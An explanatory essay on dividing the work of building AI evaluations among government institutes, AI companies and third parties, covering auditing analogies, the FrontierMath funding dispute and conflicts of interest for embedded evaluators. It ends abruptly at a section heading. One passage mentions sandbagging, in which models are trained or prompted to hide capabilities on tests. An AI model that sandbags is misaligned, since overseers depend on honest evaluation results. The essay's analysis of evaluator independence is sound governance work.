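# Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations? Dividing the Work Among Governments, AI Companies and Third Parties

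## What is being divided, and how other industries divide it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies report evaluation results when they release a model, and governments increasingly rely on these results to decide whether a model endangers the public. The candidates to build these tests include government institutes, the companies that make the models, and outside organizations ranging from university groups to small specialist non-profits. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, January 2025) examines which of them should build which tests.

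It matters who builds a test because the builder decides which harms it covers, and harms that no test covers go unmeasured. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that model makers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked at seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, and graded the detail of the reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the result and put it in context). The makers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the study chose its sources. It included outside papers only if they evaluated one of these impacts, but included release reports whether or not they did. Reporting also declined over time, which is harder to attribute to sampling. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama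 models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and environmental reporting across the industry dropped after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad."

Outsiders, for their part, cannot know how much energy a training run used, or how a company treats the workers who label its data, unless the company tells them. Having someone else build the evaluations therefore closes some gaps but creates others.

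### Developing, conducting and judging

Thurnherr and colleagues use the example of a test for whether a model could help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen. *Developing* the test means choosing the novice as the person to worry about, working out how the model's help could lead to harm, writing questions or tasks based on that, and setting the rules for scoring the answers. *Conducting* it means running the test on a particular model and collecting the results. *Judging* it means deciding whether a score of, say, 70 percent amounts to dangerous help. The memo builds on *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of auditing in other industries, and follows its three stages. The study uses "audit" broadly enough to include AI evaluations.

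Different organizations can take different stages, as they did in July 2025, when the international network of government AI institutes ran a joint test of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who did what. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model, while the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Kenya's tasks went into a framework whose harm categories, scoring and analysis came from elsewhere. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of labor caused this. The case shows that development can also be divided, and that writing the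 tasks gives an organization much less say than writing the scoring rules.

Thurnherr and colleagues warn that the stages can also overlap, for two reasons. One is that a result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was made. A low score may mean that the model lacks a skill, or that the test's builders did little to bring it out. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses the same models of how harm could occur to guide which tests it builds and to interpret the results, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

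The other reason is elicitation, the prompting, tools or extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. Evaluators often develop it by trial and error on the specific model they are testing. The AI Security Institute tries to write down its tasks, scoring, analysis and even a draft report before it receives the model, but it leaves the final prompts, tool set-up and parameters open until it has access. The last part of development therefore happens after conducting has begun, and whoever does it needs about as much access to the model as whoever runs the test. Some evaluations don't require this. A biologist, for example, can write a list of troubleshooting questions without using the model that will answer them.

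Some reformers want to separate the stages regardless. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that standards bodies write the criteria, licensed verification organizations do the testing, and regulators, courts and insurers decide what the findings mean, so that no institution both makes the rules and checks whether they are met. This is a sensible protection, but the separation is incomplete even in this scheme, because each verification organization would draw up an evaluation plan before it starts work. A rule that separates test builders from testers will probably work better for fixed question sets than for tests that somebody has to adapt to the model.

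### The actors and their interests

The government bodies are called AI safety or security institutes (AISIs). Britain's AI Security Institute dates from 2023 and has no plans to become a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not want to mandate requirements for companies. Its American counterpart, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

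Third-party evaluators are neither government bodies nor the company that built the model. They tend to specialize. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models, SecureBio on biological risk, and Transluce on tests that look inside a model. They are also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the non-profit METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, and places all the specialist auditing organizations in the United States or Britain. The AI companies hold the data, logs and models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this gives the companies control over most of the process, including what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

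Thurnherr and colleagues form four arrangements from these actors. An institute can build a test itself, an institute and contracted experts can build it jointly, a third party can build it with funding from an institute or company, or the AI company can build it. The memo then gives criteria and a two-step procedure for choosing among these arrangements.

The memo came out of a workshop. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published it on January 14, 2025. In 2024, the initiative had gathered experts to discuss what government institutes are for. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attendees saw the institutes as possible evaluators, writers of standards and coordinators of third parties. Lara Thurnherr and Robert Trager are the 2025 memo's two lead authors. Thurnherr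 had recently been a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance and co-directs the Oxford initiative.

Several of their thirteen co-authors worked for organizations with a stake in the answer. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir advised Apollo Research on policy, Seth Donoughe led SecureBio's AI team, and Oliver Sourbut worked on evaluations at the UK institute. Another co-author, Jun Shern Chan, had done evaluation research at OpenAI. The memo recommends public funding for third parties to build certain biological and cybersecurity tests, which is the kind of work SecureBio does. Apollo has since acquired a more direct interest. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, and adds that Apollo has taken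 steps toward becoming such an evaluator. Some of the people dividing up the work were thus also candidates for it. That doesn't make the memo wrong, and people who had never built an evaluation would have had less to contribute. The memo also notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so its recommendations are not necessarily the positions of Apollo, SecureBio or the British government.

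### Nine auditing regimes

Thurnherr and colleagues draw evidence on how to divide the work from Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine auditing regimes. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, securities ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. Three of the study's five authors (Merlin Stein, Amin Oueslati and Trager) also co-wrote the memo, so neither work is independent support for the other.

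Stein and colleagues wanted to know what goes together with heavy government involvement. Their main candidate is what they call *criticality*, which combines four things:

- the harm that could reach outsiders, which they read off the British government's National Risk Register;
- uncertainty about the risk, for which they used the volume of international technical standards and the share still in draft;
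- the cost of verifying a company's claims, which they judged by how invasive the test procedure is;
- the sensitivity of the information, which they took from government rules on who may see it.

They added market concentration to these, reasoning that a public body can inspect a handful of firms more easily than thousands. They measured it with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. They called a market highly concentrated if its index was above 1,000 and scored concentration as low if it was below 500. For advanced AI, they assumed two firms with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875.

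Stein and colleagues then scored each factor 3 for high, 2 for medium or 1 for low. They ranked the industries by their average score and compared that ranking with a second one, based on how much of the auditing public bodies do. The two rankings broadly agree, as the cases at either end show.

| | Nuclear cybersecurity | Aviation | Radio devices | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | High | Medium | Low | Low |
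| Uncertainty | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Cost of verification | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | High | High | High | Medium |
| Market concentration | High | High | Low | Low |
| Who collects and judges evidence | Public bodies judge; they and the plants' own staff collect | Mainly public bodies | Private auditors, whom public bodies check | Mostly private auditors |

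The government does most of the checking of nuclear operators itself, because an accident would be catastrophic, the security details are secret and there are few operators. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for any agency to test them all, and a faulty one does limited damage. Even where the government does most of the checking, private parties do some of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, delegates certification work to private designees and organizations and spends part of its effort overseeing them.

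Stein and colleagues use the cases to derive three steps for deciding who should audit. The first is to assess criticality. The auditor has to be independent of the company if the risk is severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive and verification is expensive. The second is to assess efficiency, meaning who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to handle the expected number of audits. The third is to match those needs to a type of auditor. Public bodies, and private auditors they appoint, offer more independence. Auditors the company picks, and the company's own staff, can usually move faster, and internal staff know the product best.

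For AI, the result depends on how much of a model's internals the evaluator can see. In a black-box test, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a gray-box test they also see some of its internals, and in a white-box test they see all of them. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical gray- and white-box tests, which they think could require hundreds of government staff in a country like the United States. They would leave most other checks to a private market under public supervision. These include black-box benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) and audits of a company's governance and security.

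The recommendation depends on placing AI near the critical end of the scale, but the study's scores are also consistent with other placements. AI's average score across all the factors, including scarcity of skills and public attention, could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, compared with 1.5 for securities ratings and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and address their advice to policymakers who share their reading of the risk.

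### How far the comparison carries

The middle of the ranking is less reliable than the top and bottom. The main text describes audit information about radio devices as less sensitive, but the appendix scores its sensitivity as high because of export controls. Some concentration scores also don't match the study's own cut-offs: defense contractors are rated highly concentrated with an index of 176, power grids medium with 211, and radio devices low with 557. Applying the cut-offs as written and averaging the four criticality factors with concentration raises radio devices from 1.6 to 1.8, level with power grids and above defense contractors at 1.6. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation stay at the top with 2.6, and accounting stays at the bottom with 1.4. The contrast between the extremes therefore holds, but nine cases are too few to support much beyond that.

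A bigger difficulty is that Stein and colleagues recorded who audits, but did not measure whether the audits work. They comment on each regime's strengths and weaknesses but leave these out of the scores. To draw recommendations from what industries already do, they assume, following the economist Claude Ménard's theory of governance, that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions of the industry. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that regimes also grow out of politics and accident. Securities ratings show that a regime can match the study's pattern and still fail the public. Public bodies do little of the checking there, and the study scores the possible harm to outsiders as low, using a technical failure at a major retail bank as the stand-in event. Yet its sources for the same case include an article on the rating agencies' failures in the run-up to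 the financial crisis.

The independence of public bodies is also a starting assumption, drawn from the auditing literature, and Stein and colleagues list political pressure among the exceptions. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a recent example of such pressure, a request that officials at CAISSI, nominally an independent division, report informally to a White House office.

For the memo's purposes, though, the study's main limitation is that it barely distinguishes between the actors at the development stage. Public bodies helped develop standards in all nine regimes, including those where private auditors did everything else. For AI, Stein and colleagues expect every type of auditor to take part in development, and they describe joint development as both possible and necessary. They also use "develop" differently from Thurnherr and colleagues. In the case studies by Stein and colleagues,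 developing an audit means defining and changing the rules that companies and auditors must follow. A regulator that writes a safety standard for aircraft meets this definition even if it designs no test equipment. Thurnherr and colleagues also include the work of designing the questions, prompts and scoring.

Stein and colleagues studied who should conduct and judge evaluations, and say only that the same trade-off between efficiency and public accountability "should also be considered" for development. How well it applies there depends on the test. They point out that evaluators can often develop a method on an openly available model and transfer it to a closed one. This mostly removes the secrecy and access problems that favor public bodies. But when evaluators have to develop the elicitation on an unreleased model, or write questions that draw on classified knowledge of pathogens, they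 face much the same problems as those who run the test, and the nuclear and aviation cases become relevant again.

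## Choosing who develops a given evaluation

Thurnherr and colleagues choose a developer for each evaluation separately, because the right developer depends on the evaluation. They describe each evaluation by the risk it covers and the method it uses, so two evaluations of the same risk can go to different developers. They choose among the four arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Strengths | Costs |
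|---|---|---|
| AISI alone | Information security, independence, access to classified material | Uses a lot of public resources; does not help outside test builders to grow |
| AISI with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified material | Uses a lot of public resources; takes effort to coordinate |
| Funded third parties | Growth of outside test builders, replication, freedom to try experimental methods | Less quality control, oversight and public accountability |
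| AI company | High expertise, good value for money | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

In the joint arrangement, the institute stays in charge. Contractors might write questions on their subject or work out which capabilities would make a model dangerous, and the institute builds their work into the test. Third parties work on their own, with money from public bodies, foundations or AI companies. They can take a risk on an unproven method more easily than a government agency, which has to be careful with taxpayers' money. An AI company might build tests because it has promised to or because the law requires it.

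The third-party category includes both a university group with a government grant and a small firm that depends on payments from the company whose model it tests. Only the firm has a financial reason to keep that company happy. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss this dependence but don't split the category to reflect it.

### The criteria

Four criteria depend on the risk. One is expertise in the subject, since writing even a simple set of virology questions requires knowing virology. Institutes and companies that lack this expertise can build it over time, especially if the risk is prominent in public debate.

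The sensitivity of the information also affects who should develop an evaluation. Some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons draw on classified data. Some people in private industry hold security clearances, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult outside government, and impossible with the most sensitive material. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this obstacle. Many biological tests measure how well a model explains methods or solves practical problems, and writing these does not require a clearance.

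Urgency matters if serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists. In that case, the memo recommends giving the work to whichever actor, or combination of actors, can finish first. A test that will take years to build may also be urgent, because work on it has to start early.

The last risk-related criterion is the builder's incentive to prevent the harm. The more important it is to prevent a harm, the more it matters that the builder wants to find it. If companies and third parties both have reasons to prefer a reassuring result, the government should take a bigger role. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" as a rough guide to which harms count as serious. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

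The other four criteria depend on the method. The first is how much access to the model the builder needs. Builders need a lot of access if they have to adapt the elicitation to a particular model, or if they are testing for misuse of a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) will be public. People who download the weights can retrain the model for harmful purposes, so the builder must be able to try this too. Because weights can leak, it may be wise to test some closed models as if their weights were public. Companies are more reluctant to grant access before a release than after it, although they can reduce the risk to their secrets by having outsiders work on company servers.

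Cost covers data, experts' time and computing power. Technical skill, such as knowing how to prompt a model or examine its internals, is separate from subject expertise, and a good virologist may lack it. Verifiability is how easily a government could check that someone else's test works. Thorough documentation, established standards and replication by other researchers make this easier.

### The two steps

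The first step is to work out who could build the test. The developer needs whatever subject knowledge, technical skill, security clearances, model access and money the test requires. Some of these are harder to get than others. An institute can hire programmers, but a university group can't issue its own security clearances, and outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless the company allows it or the law requires the company to give them access.

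The second step is to choose the most suitable of the capable actors, using three questions:

- Who is likely to develop an effective test fastest and most efficiently?
- Who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent this harm?
- If a capable actor's interests differ from the public's, could a public body detect that its test didn't work, and how long would that take?

Asking how quickly a government could detect a faulty test is most useful when speed and independence favor different developers. The company that made a model may be able to build a test for it fastest, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. If the harm is both severe and close, the urgency is a reason to choose the company, even though its incentives are a reason to choose an institute. A government that could spot a faulty test within days might reasonably let the company build it, but the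 company's speed is worth much less if detection would take a year.

### Three worked examples

In an appendix, Thurnherr and colleagues apply the procedure to three evaluations. Two use adversarial tests, which are attempts to make a model do something its maker tried to prevent. The third uses a human-uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

| | Biological weapons: near-white-box adversarial tests and elicitation | Biological weapons: human-uplift study with unclassified information | Cyber misuse: black-box adversarial tests |
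|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized skill | High | High | Medium |
| Information sensitivity | Classified | Low | Medium |
| Model access needed | Extensive | Little or none | Little or none |
| Harm to outsiders | High | High | High |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium | High | High |
| Standardization | Low | Medium | Low |
| Who should build it | AISI, in-house | Several funded third parties; perhaps companies too | Several funded third parties; perhaps companies too |

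The near-white-box test checks whether a model would give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Building it could require classified information, which rules out most third parties. Government weapons experts can contribute without that information leaving the government, and extensive access lets them attack the model in more ways and be more certain of the result. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore conclude that institutes are both capable and suitable. This assumes the institute can get the access the company already has. If the company refuses to share it and no law compels it to, the institute fails the first step.

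The uplift study tests whether a model could help someone by supplying information that is already public. It requires no classified material or deep access, so more actors pass the first step. The ways a model might help are numerous and uncertain, and few people are good at building biosecurity evaluations. The appendix recommends funding several third parties. It adds that governments might also require companies to develop some tests in this area, as long as others can verify them. The memo's main text considers almost the same case without reaching an answer. It says the choice depends on how urgent decision-makers think the evaluation is and how much they want to prevent the harm.

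For cyber misuse, experts work both inside and outside government, most of the necessary information is unclassified, and ordinary access to the model is enough. The recommendation is the same as for the uplift study.

### Where the procedure is loose

Thurnherr and colleagues mention nine criteria in their abstract but number only eight in the chapter that explains them. They don't weight the criteria, so the list doesn't determine how much delay a government should accept in return for more independence.

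The examples also use standardization and uncertainty about the risk, two factors that are not on the list. Both factors probably come from Stein and colleagues, who treat poorly understood risks and unstandardized tests as reasons to use an independent auditor, such as a public body. But in the memo's examples, the government develops the test with medium uncertainty, and third parties develop the two with high uncertainty.

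The other second-step inputs don't explain the answers either. Harm to outsiders is high in all three cases. Standardization is low for both the near-white-box test and the cyber test, even though they go to different builders. The government's test differs from the other two in its need for classified information and extensive model access, both of which belong to the first step. Asking only about those two things would give the same three answers as the full procedure.

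None of the three examples ends in joint development or in development by a company alone. The company-only option may be missing because all three involve severe harm, and a company working alone would make most sense where the possible harm is modest and a bad test is easy to detect. The absence of joint development is harder to explain, because the near-white-box test needs both rare skills and classified material, and according to the memo's own comparison, an institute working with contracted experts can offer both.

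Thurnherr and colleagues say they intended their procedure to make these decisions more systematic, not to be a "sufficiently detailed algorithm" for all of them. It works as a checklist that makes officials say whether they are rejecting an actor because it can't build the test or because they don't trust it to. But two officials could follow it carefully and still choose different developers for the same test.

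The memo also lists its limitations. Several criteria depend on questions that researchers have not studied enough, such as how large particular AI risks are. The answers will change as models improve and new methods appear, so public bodies should keep reviewing them. Countries also differ in their secrecy rules, their budgets and the number of capable evaluators they have.

International cooperation could also change who should develop an evaluation, because a country that shares tests with others doesn't need to be able to build every test it uses. Institutes in countries with leading AI companies might build the tests that need the most access and share them with the rest. Institutes have already pooled some work, though they divided it differently. Adan and colleagues describe a joint exercise in February 2025 in which Singapore led the tests in multiple languages, Japan translated the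 dataset into ten languages, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests.

### What an uplift study takes in practice

Thurnherr and colleagues expect uplift studies to take relatively few resources to develop because they don't require a lengthy technical or iterative process. In 2024, however, Stein and colleagues had grouped uplift studies with other tests of a model's wider effects, and said such tests have no standard methods and take significant expertise, time and resources.

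A large trial in the summer of 2025 gives some idea of who was right. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

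Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial and designed it with a researcher from METR. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial was funded by Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and they thank staff at six AI companies for help with design and operations. The arrangement resembles the memo's funded third party, except that industry and philanthropy paid instead of the government.

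The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). This includes running the trial, so development alone cost less. The total was not unusual, since METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions for AI models, cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. But the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and designing and piloting the laboratory tasks and getting ethics approval took a long time. METR considers talent, especially people who can organize such a study, a bigger obstacle than money. The memo's view of the money was therefore roughly right, but it underestimated the work.

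The length of these trials is also a problem for the memo's second step, which favors speed. METR says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. That could work if the company can tighten a model's safeguards later, but not if it can't withdraw the model, as with public weights. Officials who need an answer before a release therefore have to choose a different method, whoever builds the test.

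Even at this size, the trial was too small to answer its main question. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Based on pilot work, the organizers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with the models and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A more conclusive trial would need more participants or more time, and would probably cost more.

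Other uplift studies range from much smaller to much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only computer-based tasks, with one group of 10 novices and another of 47. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with 527 non-experts that Amazon carried out with an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, on a model Amazon had not yet released. A company working with outside experts doesn't quite fit any of the memo's four arrangements. The paper reports that having human experts grade the results adds significant cost and makes such studies hard to scale.

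Governments have shown little sign of requiring such studies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found human-uplift testing in only two of the documents it reviewed, the EU's Code of Practice and the British institute's account of its own approach to evaluations. The latter puts no duty on companies.

The Active Site trial also needed more help from the companies than the memo's inputs suggest. According to the appendix, uplift studies don't require model access. Anyone could have designed the laboratory tasks without it, but the participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Using those models presumably required the companies' agreement.

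The trial did well on verifiability because it left detailed records that others could check. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe how researchers at SecureBio and the research organization RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had counted four people in the AI group as making the wrong choice at one computer-based step, but the notebooks showed that 27 had. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain part of the low success rate, which some had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill. SecureBio staff had helped with the original trial, so the review was not fully independent. It also came out more than 14 months after the trial ended, and by then newer models had stopped making several of the mistakes.

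## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they test

An AI company that builds a test of its own model has reasons to prefer a test the model passes. A finding that the model is dangerous can delay its release, force the company to add costly safeguards or attract a regulator's attention. The company can avoid such a finding without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tasks, stopping work on elicitation early, or setting the threshold for concern just above the score it expects. Thurnherr and colleagues add that people can train or prompt a model to hide a particular capability or hit a chosen score, a practice known as sandbagging.

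A third party has a weaker version of the same problem if it will need the company again. The company can usually pick a different evaluator next time, so the current one has a reason to soften its findings even if the company never asks it to. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. A non-profit that accepts no money from AI companies still faces this pressure, because it can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives it access, and its staff may hope to work there one day.

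### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best causal evidence on how much this dependence distorts results comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator. The experiment, which Stein and colleagues cite, covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the experimenters made several changes at once:

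- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how accurate those repeat visits showed them to be.

Under the existing system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. Their reports showed only 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed 59 percent over it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by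 about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through reductions by the worst polluters.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each. This matters for AI because the repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar number, but two teams' scores for the same AI model could differ because they used different elicitation methods, so a gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

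The Gujarat auditors also had no say in the design of the test, since the state set the pollution limits and they took the readings. The developers of an AI evaluation can bias it through their choice of tasks or scoring rules, and a second team repeating the test would get the same biased answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that how evaluators are selected and paid affects how they conduct evaluations, but only indirect evidence about how they develop them.

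### FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows how a company's money can affect the development of an evaluation. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of difficult, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2 percent of them. Epoch did not acknowledge that OpenAI had paid for the work until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems.

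In January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly, Epoch's associate director Tamay Besiroglu explained that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the project, and it had not named the lab. Epoch's *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025) then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Besiroglu also mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

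There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company that can read the problems knows what kind of mathematics to prepare a model for, and its competitors don't. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the difference, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power and that the two had used different sets of problems. The gap shows why people wanted a result from someone other than the benchmark's owner, though it doesn't show that the earlier score was dishonest.

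Epoch said it should have been more open with its contributors and promised to disclose funding and data access earlier in future. Such disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a score. Epoch also kept the 50 solutions private so that it could check whether a model did unusually well on the problems whose answers OpenAI had seen. Neither measure changed who owned the test. In the memo's terms, FrontierMath was a funded third-party evaluation, but its funder was also one of the companies Epoch would be testing.

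### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic gave details in October. It provided METR staff with equipment and workspace but kept the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

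Evaluators embedded among a company's staff can learn things that no outside test would reveal, but they are less independent because the company can end the arrangement. Gyges argues that the comparison with banking fails here because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, responded to the companies' announcements with an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

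- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. Companies may redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
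- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they reach one.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Large consultancies will find the condition on other business hardest to meet, because they may also earn money by installing models from the companies they test for clients. Trager, one of the memo's lead authors, and Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, both signed the letter in a personal capacity.

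The letter cites AEF-1, a standard the Forum published in December 2025, as an example of how to write down such conditions. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum.

### Objections to AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard leaves out most of the conflicts that matter. His main example is the checklist's employment question, which asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. He points out that someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare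 competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

A conflict of interest can also make an evaluator too harsh. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but would not rule out the arrangement for that reason alone. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

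He also objects that the standard can't deal with companies using future access as leverage, and that it lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The argument about donors comes from an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, in which Bak-Coleman (2026) maps the links between AI companies, wealthy investors' charities and the evaluators those charities fund. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors paid for environmental inspectors through a charity. He then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment."

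METR's funding model partly addresses the problem of independence. METR says that it runs on donations and takes no payment from the frontier companies it assesses, though they have given it model access and free tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage). The tokens are valuable to METR, which uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, but they are not a fee that a company can raise or lower according to the result.

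Another reply is that very few people can do this work. The specialist organizations are small, and AI companies are where many people learn how frontier models work. A rule that excluded everyone with a recent job at a company, a friend there or a donor with AI shares could leave nobody qualified to do the evaluation. This is a good reason not to ban such people, but they can still be required to disclose their ties, since disclosure takes almost no effort and excludes nobody. A rule could also limit their role instead of excluding them. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panelist with a tie to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator could let a former employee explain a company's systems while someone else writes the conclusions.

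Donors' stakes are harder to judge. Money that passes through a foundation gives an AI company less control than a contract does, since the company can't withdraw it after a bad report. But a donor who owns AI shares may still prefer some findings to others, and may fund people who already agree with the donor about which risks matter. That influence would affect which evaluations those people develop, so a reader couldn't detect it by checking the results of any single evaluation.

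### A hard case: METR at Anthropic

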